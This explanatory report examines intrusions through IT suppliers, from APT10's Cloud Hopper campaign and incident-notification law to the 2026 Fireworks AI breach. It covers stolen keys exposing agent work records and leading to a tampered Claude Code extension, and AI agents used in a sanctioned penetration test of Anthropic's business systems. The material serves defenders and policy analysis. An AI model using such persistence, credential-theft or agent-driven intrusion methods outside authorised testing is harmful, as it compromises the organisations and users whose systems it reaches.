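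### New tools after each exposure

APT10's victims could search for the names, files and domains listed in public reports, but the group could also learn from those reports which of its tools it could no longer rely on. The US Department of Justice alleges that the group changed or abandoned domains and malware whenever a report exposed them, and PwC UK and BAE Systems found a similar pattern.

| What became public | What APT10 did |
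|---|---|
| February 2007: InfraGard, a partnership between the FBI and US businesses, lists domains the group is using | Stops using those domains |
| August 2013: FireEye describes the Poison Ivy malware in detail | Drops Poison Ivy and moves to PlugX |
| By late 2016: many reports link PlugX to groups in China | Tests versions of Quasar and introduces ChChes and RedLeaves |
| April 2017: PwC UK and BAE Systems publish their report on Cloud Hopper | Begins using new variants of malware and new domains |

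The group could make these changes because it had plenty of replacements. It had opened some of the accounts behind its roughly 1,300 domains as early as 2010. It could also point a domain at a new server without changing the malware on a victim's machine, so blocking only the old server's address would have achieved little.

APT10 could change its malware without breaking in again. PwC UK and BAE Systems saw it regularly install updates and new programs on machines it already controlled. After a report came out, the group could update its malware more easily than victims could find it, because it knew exactly which machines to update, while a victim had to search all of its machines for signs of a program that might already be gone.

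The Australian case fits this pattern less well than it seems to. The April 2017 report had named both RedLeaves and PlugX, so when the intruders there changed malware three weeks later, they replaced one exposed program with another. The new copy may have differed enough to escape antivirus software, or the intruders may have planned the change before the report appeared.

Exposure did set the group back. Its activity and that of related groups fell in 2013 and 2014, and PwC UK and BAE Systems note that many analysts put this down to a public report on another Chinese group, APT1. New malware also takes time to write and test. Still, the group showed little sign of fear. One of its tools contained an obscene message about antivirus software, and one of its domain names seemed to mock the US National Security Agency. Mike McLellan, a research director at Secureworks, told Barry and Volz that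 he had not seen many Chinese groups mock researchers in this way.

### The counterstrike of early 2017

Defenders made their first serious joint attempt to remove the intruders in early 2017. Several security firms, compromised providers and dozens of victims took part, according to Barry and Volz, whose article is the only detailed public account. Some of the providers had at first resisted sharing information, but became more cooperative after Western governments pressured them.

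The investigators began by putting false entries in calendars on victims' systems, so that IT executives appeared to be going away for a weekend meeting. They assumed that the intruders were reading the calendars, and wanted them to believe that nobody suspected anything.

The investigators then shut down compromised accounts and isolated infected servers outside the intruders' usual hours. The group's working day in China ended by late morning in London and early morning in New York, so defenders could have done this during the afternoon in London or an ordinary working day in New York. If they cut off every route during those hours, the intruders would have no chance to install anything new before they lost access.

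APT10 soon came back. Investigators told Barry and Volz that it was now targeting new victims, including financial services companies and IBM. It had become better at hiding and sent its traffic through several layers of anonymous servers.

The evidence that the counterstrike failed is mixed, although the group's return is usually taken as proof that it did. Barry and Volz write that the group turned to new victims, and do not describe it getting back into the companies that had taken part. It may have been shut out of those companies for good. If so, it had lost valuable access and had to start again elsewhere, which is about as much as any victim can hope for, since a victim cannot stop an intruder from attacking others.

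Other companies were still compromised. At one in Australia, the intruders installed new malware in April and May 2017, so the counterstrike had either missed that company or not yet reached it. IBM was investigating an attack as late as the summer of 2018, according to Reuters. It dealt with some infections by replacing hard drives and reinstalling the operating system. This reliably removes malware from a computer's drive, but an intruder with a valid password can still log in to the rebuilt machine. IBM says it has no evidence that the attackers compromised its own or its clients' sensitive data.

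In 2019 the security firm SecurityScorecard found thousands of internet addresses that were still contacting APT10's network between April and mid-November. This probably means that many machines had never been cleaned, but it does not show that anybody was still using the access, because malware contacts its operators automatically. US officials and security firms had seen the group's activity drop that year, but McConkey did not think it had gone away, telling Barry and Volz that "whatever they are doing at the minute isn't visible to us."

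### Visma: 18 days instead of years

The 2018 intrusion at Visma, a Norwegian supplier of business software and IT services, was much shorter. Visma had at least 850,000 customers, so an intruder who stayed there could have reached many other companies.

On 17 August the intruders logged in to Visma's remote access system with an employee's stolen credentials, outside her normal working hours, according to Recorded Future's *APT10 Targeted Norwegian MSP and US Companies in Sustained Campaign*, written with the security firm Rapid7. They logged in regularly over the rest of the month with two employees' accounts. They installed malware on 30 August, and again on another part of the network on 4 September, which gave them two separate access points. They also copied the database of user accounts from a domain controller.

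Visma's security chief, Espen Johansen, said that the first sign of the attack came on 4 September, 18 days after the first login. Newsinenglish.no's *China blamed for hack into Visma* reports that by then, or soon afterwards, the intruders had the usernames and encrypted passwords of nearly all of Visma's roughly 8,500 employees. Johansen pointed out that they would have needed time to use the encrypted passwords. ACSC considered the same type of file easy to decrypt, so Visma probably had little time to make the stolen passwords useless.

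Accounts differ on who first noticed the intrusion. Visma says its own systems raised the first warning, and it then compared its internal alerts with information from Rapid7. Recorded Future writes that the incident came to light after Rapid7 notified Visma. Both may be right if Visma received the alert but did not understand how serious it was until it heard from Rapid7.

Rapid7 helped discover the Visma break-in partly because the intruders were careless. While investigating a break-in at a clothing company, the firm found that the intruders were storing the stolen data in a Dropbox account that also contained files from Visma. If they had used a separate account for each victim, Visma would have had to rely on its own alerts.

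Stubbs (2019), in *China hacked Norway's Visma to steal client secrets*, reports that Johansen was confident the intruders reached no client networks, though he added that the attack "could have been catastrophic". Priscilla Moriuchi of Recorded Future said that Visma had prevented attacks on its clients by catching the intruders early. Neither was neutral, because Visma and Recorded Future were each other's customers. But nobody has published evidence against their account, and 18 days is a short time to break into a provider, learn how it connects to its clients and move into their networks.

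Visma may not have been a victim of APT10. Recorded Future attributed the intrusion to that group, but Secureworks says the intruders were APT31. Recorded Future based its attribution partly on the intruders' use of a version of Trochilus, a program whose source code anyone can download. It also warned in its report that researchers would probably reclassify part of what they then called APT10 as a new group. Secureworks may well be right. If so, the case is not evidence that APT10 was still attacking providers in 2018. It is still a useful comparison, because these intruders also entered a provider with stolen credentials and copied its account database, but the provider stopped them before they could stay for years.

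Visma could also spot a suspicious login by its timing more easily than the clients of a compromised provider can. A login outside an employee's normal working hours stands out, but one from a provider's support account can look normal at almost any hour.

### What an eviction has to cover

An eviction lasts only if it closes every way back in at the same time, and some of those are outside the client's control.

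| What can let an intruder return | What the eviction has to include | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Malware on overlooked or inactive machines | A search of every machine, including those sending no suspicious traffic, and a rebuild of the infected ones | Client and provider, each on its own network |
| Stolen passwords | New passwords for every exposed account when the malware goes, with a double reset for the Windows ticket account | Client and provider |
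| The provider's connection to the client | Closure until the provider is clean, then new accounts | Client and provider together |
| Access to the responders' messages and calendars | Planning on separate computers and accounts | Whoever runs the eviction |
| Knowledge of the network | Close monitoring afterwards, since the client cannot take this knowledge back | Client |

Infected machines are easy to miss while the malware on them is inactive. During the long gap in the Australian timeline, the malware was still installed, but its domain did not point to any of the group's servers. Anyone who searched only for connections to those servers would have found none.

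When to act is harder to decide. The NSA and other agencies advise defenders to understand all of an intruder's access before doing anything the intruder can see. This gives defenders the best chance of removing the intruder completely, but it leaves the intruder inside in the meantime. At HP the intruders used the time before evictions to take data, and in Australia they reached 12 more machines. Waiting probably makes sense when intruders have had years to spread, because a hasty removal will miss too much. But Visma's intruders had been inside for less than three weeks, and waiting would have given them more time to decrypt passwords and find a way to the clients.

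Jermaine Roebuck, an official at CISA, told MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, that the agency had seen organisations struggle over the years to choose the right steps for removing intruders and to put them in the right order. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) announced software that uses a database of countermeasures to build an eviction plan based on what the intruders have done.

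A client can use a response plan to decide which of its own accounts to reset and which machines to isolate, but not to clean its provider's network. The client has to close its connection to the provider or persuade the provider to act. It can do neither until it knows that the provider has been breached, and HPE did not always fully inform its clients.

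## What providers told their clients, and what the law now requires

A client can rarely detect intruders inside its provider, because most of the evidence is on the provider's machines. Unless the client notices something odd on its own systems, it depends on the provider, a security firm or a government to tell it.

### Why providers kept quiet

Stubbs and colleagues found that providers withheld information from hacked clients because they worried about legal liability and bad publicity. A client that learns of a break-in may sue or leave, and a provider with hundreds of clients could face many lawsuits and departures.

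Some clients did not want openness either, and much about the campaign stayed out of public view because hacked companies asked for secrecy. Ericsson's security chief, Pär Gunnarsson, told Reuters that companies would all benefit from "a higher degree of transparency" but declined to discuss specific incidents.

Many legal duties to notify at the time also depended on what the intruders had taken. American state laws on data breaches, for example, cover personal details such as Social Security numbers, but generally not a manufacturer's designs. APT10 allegedly deleted its archives, so a provider could often say truthfully that it had no proof of loss. Barry and Volz report that HPE, around the time it spun off its services arm, said in public filings that there had been no "security breaches" resulting in material losses. A company could write this after years of intrusions if it knew of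 no large loss.

### Sabre and the White Wolf memo

The most specific allegation concerns Sabre, whose reservation systems serve tens of thousands of hotels and hundreds of airlines. In 2015, investigators found that HP machines dedicated to Sabre were sending out large amounts of data. They worried that China might learn where executives and US officials were travelling, and that its agents could then approach or follow them in person. CERT-EU, the computer emergency team for the EU's institutions, stated in its memo *Western technology firms targeted by Chinese threat actors* (2019) that China "was able to track" such travellers, but the memo summarises the Reuters investigation, which described only a risk. Sabre says it lost no traveller data.

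Former HPE employees told Stubbs and colleagues that HP's managers grudgingly gave security staff the access they needed to investigate, and cautioned them against telling Sabre everything. "Limiting knowledge to the customer was key," one said. HPE replied that the security of customer data was always its top priority, which does not address the employees' account.

Sabre knew something at the time, since it says it disclosed an incident in 2015 involving servers managed by an unnamed third party. The allegation is therefore that HP told Sabre less than HP knew. Nobody has published what HP left out, so it is hard to say whether a fuller account would have changed what Sabre did. But because HP managed the machines, Sabre's investigation of what it had lost must have depended partly on evidence from HP.

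In a 2016 memo about an investigation code-named White Wolf, HPE's legal department told staff not to discuss the investigation, how the matter affected the company or how the company was responding with anyone outside the project. The only reason the department gave, in the passages Reuters quoted, was that the matter was sensitive.

The ban may have had an innocent purpose. The intruders reportedly had access to HPE's incident response team, so it made sense to let as few people as possible know about the investigation. Taken literally, though, the ban also covered clients, since the quoted passages make no exception for them. Security staff at other providers worked under similar restrictions and often could not discuss the inquiry even with colleagues outside it. Some employees who dealt with clients every day may therefore have had nothing to tell them.

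The memo shows that HPE wanted secrecy, but not that it decided to deceive its clients. The former employees' account of Sabre is stronger evidence of deception, although the employees are unnamed and HPE has not published its side in detail.

### Notices, denials and false all-clears

HPE warned some clients. American Airlines told the Journal that HPE notified it in 2015 of a cybersecurity incident involving "their systems", presumably HPE's. The airline then found no evidence that intruders had reached its own systems or data. HPE's staff also privately briefed executives of the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls about the intrusion that HPE's analysts had noticed in early 2017.

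Investigators inside and outside government told Barry and Volz that many of the big providers had tried to stonewall clients. HPE's spokesman, Adam Bauer, said the company had "worked diligently" to fix the intrusions for its customers, and called it "patently false" that HPE had been less than fully cooperative with government authorities. That denial doesn't cover what HPE told its clients, since a company can cooperate fully with the FBI while telling its clients little. IBM said it had worked individually with clients "who have expressed concerns", which would leave out any client that didn't know about the problem.

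HPE reportedly gave clients the all-clear while intruders were returning to the clients' networks, which was a different kind of failure. Barry and Volz report that HPE had not seen the intruders come back, and if so, it was telling clients what it believed. A mistaken all-clear may be worse for a client than silence, because a client that has heard nothing might keep looking.

Governments knew about some of the break-ins and tried to warn clients through the providers. Jeanette Manfra, then a senior cybersecurity official at the US Department of Homeland Security, said the department had asked providers to notify their customers, but added, "We can't force their hand." Providers did not always pass the warnings on. By late 2019, according to Barry and Volz, department officials were so frustrated that they were working on new federal contract terms to make providers comply with future investigations.

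### The law in December 2026

Manfra's complaint is a useful test of the rules governments have written since, because most require a company to tell the authorities and fewer require it to tell the client.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Duty to tell the client | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU) | Medium and large providers, among many others, to a national authority | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 hours, final report a month later | Qualified | Applies since October 2024 |
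| DORA (EU) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms, to their regulator | 4 hours after classing an incident as major, and at most 24 hours after learning of it | Suppliers' duties to the financial firm come mainly through contracts | Applies since January 2025 |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | Medium and large providers, among others, to the Information Commission | First notice in 24 hours, full report in 72 hours | Yes, if the client is likely to have suffered harm | Not yet law |
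| CIRCIA (US) | Critical infrastructure companies, to CISA | 72 hours, or 24 hours for ransom payments | No | Final rule awaiting White House approval |
| Federal contract rule (US) | Contractors with sensitive government data, to the government | 72 hours | Yes, because the government is the client | Proposed |

NIS2 replaced an older EU directive that did not cover managed service providers as a category. It began to apply in member states in October 2024, according to Slaughter and May's *What will the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill mean for your organisation* (2025). But a directive binds companies through national laws, and several countries passed theirs late.

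Under Article 23 of the directive as adopted in 2022, a provider must, "where appropriate", tell clients about a significant incident that is likely to harm the delivery of its service. This duty fits an outage better than it fits espionage, because APT10 needed the providers' services to keep running normally. The article also requires a provider that learns of a significant cyber threat to tell clients who could be affected what they can do about it. This second duty may fit espionage better, and a lawyer for a client in Ericsson's position would probably rely on it.

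The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) puts the main reporting duty on the financial firm. A bank must report a major incident even if it began at a supplier, but it can only report what it knows. DORA therefore also requires the bank's contracts with technology suppliers to include certain terms, such as a duty to help after an incident. Among the clients that the Journal linked to breached providers, Deutsche Bank and Allianz would benefit from these terms, but Ericsson and Sabre would not because they aren't financial firms.

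The British bill is the closest of the five to a direct response to Cloud Hopper. The UK government's *Relevant managed service providers* (2025) uses the campaign as a case study, along with a 2024 attack that went through a provider and exposed the data of about 270,000 serving and former military personnel. The government acknowledged there that nobody regulated the security of managed services in Britain, more than eight years after PwC UK and BAE Systems published their report.

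The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) widens the definition of an incident to include events "capable of having" a harmful effect. At present British regulators hear only about incidents that have caused significant disruption, as the UK government's *Summary of the Bill* explains, so they miss hackers who have broken in but not yet disrupted anything. After sending its full report to the regulator, a provider would have to work out which customers the incident had probably harmed, give them the relevant details and keep them informed, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). This would apply even if the provider's service never went down.

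How much this would cover is still uncertain because the government will set the exact thresholds for providers in later regulations. For digital services such as online marketplaces, the bill as introduced lists factors that make an incident significant, including whether it is likely to compromise users' data or affect users' own systems. Cloud Hopper would meet both if the same factors applied to providers, but a high threshold could exclude a quiet intrusion with no proven theft.

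The bill is not yet law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords are due to consider the bill again on 7 December. Even after it becomes law, the reporting duties will not start until ministers have consulted on further regulations and Parliament has received them.

The United States is further behind on general reporting, although Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024, missed an October 2025 legal deadline to finish it, and sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that it was still there on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *Last Call for Public Comment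 on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) that the government has not released the final text, so companies do not know how far CISA changed its definition of who must report.

The contract rule works differently because the client, the federal government, writes it. Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line*, reports that contractors would have to tell the government within 72 hours of discovering unauthorised access to "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret. An earlier draft gave them eight hours and also covered suspected incidents. The Aerospace Industries Association asked for 30 days. Lawyers told Starks the rule could arrive by the end of 2026, and that the government could use the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, to penalise contractors whose security falls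 short.

This would have mattered in Cloud Hopper, because IBM's clients included the US Army and the Department of the Interior. It would not help a private company using the same provider unless that company has negotiated similar terms.

### Ericsson and Sabre under these rules

None of the five rules was in force while APT10 was inside HP and HPE. The first to cover providers began to apply in October 2024, nine years after the discovery at Sabre and eight after Ericsson traced an intrusion to HPE. The US Defense Department already had a 72-hour reporting term for its contractors. That term could have obliged Huntington Ingalls to report in 2017 if the intruders had reached systems holding protected defence data, but it did not require HPE to tell its client anything.

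Sabre's case is the clearer example of what the rules would have changed, because HP knew in 2015 that machines dedicated to Sabre were sending data out. If the British bill had been in force then, HP would have had to notify the regulator within a day and then give Sabre the relevant details. Sabre would still have heard that year, but HP's managers would have had much less room to limit what they told it.

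Sabre is an American company, however, and the British duty covers only managed services that a provider supplies in the UK. CIRCIA is more likely to apply, and it would have required HP to report to the government. The FBI already knew about infected HPE machines, having warned the company in 2015, but the report would have given officials more detail, and they might have used it to warn Sabre themselves. When Chris Butera of CISA announced a new reporting form, he said that the agency uses such reports to "warn potential targets". HP would still have had no duty under CIRCIA to tell its client, which is the gap that Manfra described.

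The date when HP would have had to notify Ericsson is harder to fix. HP found malicious code in 2012, but a provider can only notify the clients it believes are at risk, and public accounts do not show when HP first connected the intruders with Ericsson. A plausible date is 2015, when HPE merged its investigations. Ericsson found the connection itself in September 2016, so under a strict rule it might have learned about a year earlier. NIS2 best fits a Swedish client, but HPE could have argued that NIS2 did not require it to notify Ericsson because its service to Ericsson was running normally. An authority would probably have received a report in 2015 or 2016, and Ericsson might have received a warning.

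All of these estimates assume that the provider knew about the intrusion. The deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, discovers it or reasonably believes that it has happened. They would not have prevented the mistaken all-clears, because HPE had not seen the intruders return. They could even give a provider a reason not to look too hard for intrusions. If HP's managers were reluctant to let their own staff investigate when they had no duty to report the results, a 24-hour deadline might not have made them more willing. The British bill and NIS2 try to address this by also requiring providers to manage security risks, which gives a regulator grounds to act against a provider that neglects to look.

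A provider that warned hundreds of clients within days might also have alerted the intruders to a coming eviction, since APT10 was apparently watching some of the defenders. A provider could reduce this risk by telephoning a few named people at each client, but it would still have to trust every one of them to keep quiet. The risk is a reasonable argument for delaying a notice by days or weeks while an eviction is under way, but it does not justify withholding information for years.

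Clients may also distrust a warning, since a message telling them to change their passwords looks much like a phishing email. Business Quarter cites a survey in which 46% of 1,000 British adults had questioned whether a message was genuine. The survey came from Exclaimer, which sells email products, and covered the general public, so it is weak evidence about corporate security teams. The accompanying advice to agree on a trusted channel beforehand is still sensible.

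### Labelling vendors and recruiting platforms

These rules would give an AI developer that outsources its IT to a large provider much the same protection as Ericsson. They would give it less protection with most of its other suppliers.

The British definition of a managed service has two main parts. The supplier must manage the customer's IT systems on an ongoing basis, and it must do so by connecting to those systems or having some other access to them. A data-labelling vendor whose workers log in to a developer's tools may meet the second part, but it does not manage the developer's systems. A recruiting platform normally does neither. The NIS2 definition also depends on whether the supplier runs or maintains the customer's technology. Individual contractors would fall outside the British rule anyway, because it exempts small businesses.

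British regulators could also designate a firm of any size as a "critical supplier". The firm would have to supply directly to an essential service, a regulated digital service or a managed service provider, and an incident at the firm would have to be able to cause disruption that significantly affects the economy or daily life. A labelling vendor is an unlikely candidate, because stolen training data or a stolen password for a developer's network could do the developer great harm without disrupting anything.

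British rules already cover online marketplaces, and a recruiting platform on which companies sign contracts with freelancers could arguably count as one. If it did, the bill would require it to notify affected customers. No regulator appears to have decided whether such platforms count.

In the United States, a labelling vendor that handled controlled unclassified information under a federal contract would have to report a breach of that data to the government. CIRCIA might cover a large vendor as part of the IT sector, depending on the final text, but the vendor would report to CISA, not to the AI developer.

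The law most likely to require such a supplier to tell the developer about a breach is an older privacy law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018. A firm that processes personal data on a client's behalf must tell the client about a breach of that data without undue delay. This duty would often apply to a vendor whose workers rate real users' conversations. It does not cover the developer's instructions to labellers, its unreleased test questions or its passwords, unless the breach also exposes personal data. A recruiting platform usually holds its applicants' details for its own purposes, in which case it would have to notify the data protection authority and sometimes the applicants, but not the developer.

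Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government proposed an amendment to the bill on 19 October 2026 so that it can learn how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The details depend on further regulations and consultation with industry. Until then, if a break-in at a labelling vendor involves no personal data, a developer that wants to be told about it will mostly have to rely on its contract with the vendor.

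## IT outsourcers, help desks and hosted software

Like most large companies, an AI developer may pay outside firms to manage its laptops, staff accounts, help desk, office software and hosting. Of the developer's suppliers, these firms most resemble the providers in Cloud Hopper. Since 2018, intruders have reached the clients of such firms by attacking the tools the firms use to manage computers, persuading help desks to hand over accounts, and stealing keys that clients had given to hosted services.

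Criminals were behind several of the best-documented cases. They generally wanted money quickly, whereas APT10 wanted lasting access. The cases are still useful because an espionage group could use the same access more patiently.

### Remote-management tools

APT10 had to search a provider's network for the jump servers that led to clients. Remote-management software can save an intruder that search, because it lets a provider control many clients' machines from a single server. The provider installs a small program on each machine and can then update, repair or take over any of them. ACSC (2026) notes that both providers and large companies' own IT departments use N-central, a remote-management tool from the American company N-able.

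In late July 2026, intruders began using a flaw in N-central that gave them administrator control of a server without logging in. N-able wrote on 1 August, in the first of several posts titled *N-central Security Update* (2026), that it had seen an unusual number of licensing faults the day before. It told customers on older versions to upgrade because later versions already fixed the problem. The next day it released an emergency patch for a second flaw. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-18577* (2026) traces the second flaw to an incomplete fix for the first, so customers who upgraded as advised on 1 August were probably still exposed. N-able found a related way to break in on 6 August and patched that too.

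Installing the patches did not remove intruders who were already inside. N-able said on 10 August that the intruders had used N-central's remote-control function to connect to clients' computers and had set up tunnels there. A tunnel is a connection that a computer opens to an outside service, through which somebody can reach the computer later. These tunnels kept working after the intruders lost access to N-central. The intruders had also created new accounts and reset existing ones. N-able therefore told customers who had patched more than a few days late to treat their networks as potentially compromised, even if its scanning tool found nothing.

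Sophos' *N-able N-central exploitation results in RMM tool deployment* describes one victim. The intruder got in on 3 August, the day after the first patch came out, and used the N-central server to reach a backup server, domain controllers and application servers. The intruder then reset the passwords of several administrator accounts, created an account named after a common backup product, and installed at least six other remote-access programs. Help desks use most of these programs legitimately, so finding one on a machine doesn't prove a break-in. Evicting the intruder would have meant checking every copy, finding the tunnels (some disguised as Microsoft software) and replacing the passwords, all at about the same time.

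Few victims are publicly known. *N-able N-central Flaw Sees Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the security firm Huntress had seen one affected customer by 3 August. Sophos also found one, and N-able spoke of "a limited number". These counts may understate the damage, because one affected N-central customer can be a provider with many clients of its own. None of these accounts identifies the intruders or mentions an AI developer among the victims.

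On 6 September N-able disclosed another flaw in N-central that intruders were exploiting before a fix existed. In November a researcher published more than 30 unpatched flaws at once, and the company took N-central offline, as Arghire (2026) reports in *N-able Takes N-central Offline as Researcher Drops Over 30 Zero-Days*. Attacks began soon afterwards, according to a follow-up, *Hackers Target N-central Zero-Days as N-able Rushes Patches* (2026). An intruder who lost access to a provider in August therefore had at least two more chances to regain it through N-central before the end of the year.

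### Help desks that reset passwords

Part of a help desk's job is to restore access for people who have lost it. If a client outsources its help desk, the person who decides whether a caller is genuine works for another company and has probably never met any of the client's staff.

Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, sued its IT outsourcer Cognizant in a California court in July 2025 for about $380 million. It alleges that in August 2023 someone phoned the help desk Cognizant ran for it, pretended to be an employee and asked for a new password. According to the complaint, the agent supplied one without checking who was calling, and also reset the employee's multi-factor authentication. The caller then allegedly did the same with the account of an employee in IT security. Clorox had to take systems offline and process orders by hand, and for a time shops ran short of its products.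 It attributes about $49 million of its losses to repairs and most of the rest to lost business.

Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it had reasonably performed, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. It blamed the damage on Clorox's own weak defences. Clorox's complaint quotes from transcripts of the calls, which makes its account of the resets fairly credible. Cognizant's reply is mostly about who should have limited the damage once the caller was inside the network. Both companies could be right, since the help desk may have given away an account it should have protected, and Clorox's network may have let an intruder with that account reach too much.

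The attack on the British retailer Marks and Spencer began in a similar way. The company's chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee in July 2025 that the attackers got in on 17 April through "sophisticated impersonation" involving a third party. The attackers stole customer data, and the company stopped taking online orders for about six weeks. It expected the attack to cut its operating profit by around £300 million before insurance and other savings.

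Press reports identified the third party as Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), which ran the retailer's help desk and is one of the eight providers that Reuters named in its Cloud Hopper investigation. TCS said that none of its systems or users had been compromised. The press reports and this statement could both be true, because a help-desk agent deceived by a caller can reset a password from an uncompromised system and account. However, the statement does not confirm the reports, and neither company has published a record of the call. Marks and Spencer changed help-desk suppliers that summer, but both companies said the tender had begun in January, before the attack.

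Reports linked both attacks to Scattered Spider, a loose network of mostly young, English-speaking criminals. The method has a drawback for an espionage group, because an employee whose password has been reset can no longer log in and will probably call the help desk within a day. The passwords APT10 stole still worked for their owners, so nobody had a reason to complain. A caller could get around this by choosing an employee on long leave, or by using the few hours before the employee notices to create a less visible foothold. An automatic message to the employee and their manager after every reset would shorten those hours.

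### Keys that clients give to hosted services

An API key is a string of characters that one program sends to another in place of a username and password. Nobody has to approve a prompt on a phone, so anyone who copies the key can often use it from anywhere. Companies give many of these keys to hosted services, which need them to fetch the companies' data or act on their behalf.

Fireworks AI, a Californian company, runs AI models on its servers for other businesses. It has more than 10,000 customers, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered that somebody was using its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), which compares the companies' notices, reports that the intruder captured API keys and other secrets that customers had stored with Fireworks for testing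 their models. Uber, Notion and Cursor (which makes an AI coding tool) each traced its own incident to Fireworks.

| Client | What Fireworks had | What the intruder reached | Dates in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Credentials for a cloud environment that Uber had built for it | Drivers' licence data | Entry on 7 October; Uber learned of it on 9 October |
| Cursor | A key to stored records of its coding agents' work | The records, and credentials left in them | Tampered software online for about 11 hours on 29 October |
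| Notion | Transcripts of conversations with Notion's AI | Some of the transcripts | Notion learned of it on 2 November |

Uber's case is closest to Cloud Hopper. The intruder used the supplier's valid credentials where the supplier was expected to be, and Uber's alerts never went off. State filings listed nearly 7,900 affected people by mid-November, according to *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI* (Stan, 2026). Uber cut its data connections to Fireworks on the day it heard of the intrusion. Ericsson could not have cut off HPE without losing its IT support, so a client can probably evict an intruder faster when the supplier only processes data than when it runs the client's computers.

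The damage went further at Cursor. The records of its agents' work contained credentials that nobody had removed, and these led to a tampered version of an extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in the store from which Cursor's users download extensions. According to David's summary of Cursor's notice, a key held by a supplier exposed this second set of credentials, which then exposed Cursor's own customers. Many of these customers write software for a living, so a working malicious extension could have given the intruder a way into their employers' systems too.

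Notion's loss was smaller. Arghire (2026) reports in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* that the intruder got transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and that Notion could not tell who most of the transcripts belonged to. When a supplier receives conversations without names, a thief learns less about any one person, but the victims are harder to warn.

Fireworks said in its first notice that it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets or training data. On 9 November, after an outside investigation, it said the intruder had reached datasets and incomplete model weights for a limited set of accounts. Like HPE's mistaken all-clears, the first notice may well have honestly described what the company knew, but a client who relied on it would have been falsely reassured for a month.

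Part of the harm came from a second intrusion. On 23 October, an intruder broke into a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and the next day moved from there to Fireworks' development machines. Fireworks was then 18 days into its response to the first intrusion. Few of the clients who had chosen Fireworks can have known about the cloud company.

Fireworks blames a criminal group that sells stolen access to AI models. It has not explained how its internal credentials were first stolen, and David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three clients' losses. Other hosted services have also been breached. SecurityWeek reported that Braintrust, which stores its clients' keys to AI services, told administrators to replace them after a break-in in May 2026. WorkOS, Northflank and Trigger.dev all disclosed hacks around the beginning of November,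 and *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) connects these to a trade in stolen AI access. This trade gives criminals a reason to collect AI companies' keys in bulk, and a state group might buy from them instead of breaking in itself.

### State groups since 2018

Groups working for governments have also continued to use suppliers. In March 2025 Microsoft reported that Silk Typhoon, which it describes as a Chinese state espionage group, had begun using common IT products such as remote-management tools and cloud applications for initial access. Since late 2024 the group had been stealing API keys and credentials from companies that manage administrator accounts, cloud applications or cloud data for others. It then used the stolen keys and credentials to break into those companies' customers, particularly in state and local government and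 the IT sector. Microsoft saw the intruders reset administrator accounts, create new users and clear logs. They looked for material on US government policy and law enforcement investigations, among other things.

This is close to the Cloud Hopper route. APT10 mostly needed a person's password and a path through the provider's network, but an API key often works directly against the client's cloud systems, so the intruder may never have to log in to a jump server where somebody could notice.

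In September 2025 Google described a set of intrusions that used malware called BRICKSTORM. Its investigators had been responding to them since March at law firms, technology companies, hosted software providers and outsourcing firms. Google attributed them to a group it calls UNC5221 and related groups, with suspected links to China. Other companies have treated UNC5221 and Silk Typhoon as the same group, but Google does not. Google thought the intruders targeted at least some of the hosted software providers to reach their customers' data or systems.

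The intruders had been inside for an average of 393 days before anyone found them. They went unnoticed for so long largely because BRICKSTORM ran on network equipment and on servers that host virtual computers, most of which cannot run ordinary security software. APT10 had similarly preferred support machines that administrators ignored, but administrators who searched hard for those machines could at least have installed antivirus software on them. Many victims no longer had logs from the time of the break-in, so Google could not establish how the intruders had entered. The 18 months of logs that ACSC recommended after the Australian intrusion would have covered a break-in of average length, but not the longest ones.

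The 393-day average also allows a rough estimate of retention, the chance that access survives a given year. If the chance of discovery were the same every day, about 40% of the intrusions would have lasted more than a year. The true share could be quite different, because nobody knows whether the risk is constant and the average leaves out intrusions that are still undiscovered. Discovery does not always end access. At one victim, the intruders installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM after the investigation had started and set it to stay silent until a date several months away.

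### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

Breaches at ordinary business suppliers have already affected AI developers. In November 2025 an attacker broke into Mixpanel, which analysed web traffic for OpenAI, and exported a dataset with limited information about some of OpenAI's customers. OpenAI said the break-in did not affect its own systems or expose any passwords, API keys or conversations.

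In October 2026, a test by Cathedral, a security startup founded some months earlier by four former staff of the US government's DOGE office, went further into a developer's systems. Cathedral used AI agents to test Anthropic's systems under a programme that lets outsiders look for and report weaknesses. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents found ways in through third-party software for sales, human resources and IT. They reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced models.

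Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited part of these systems. It said the agents got some business contact details and basic account records but never reached customers' conversations, Claude's responses, source code or model weights. That leaves open whether this kind of access could lead to the weights, but an intruder can learn from messages and meeting transcripts who works on what and who has access to which systems, much as APT10 did from lists of users and computers in Australia.

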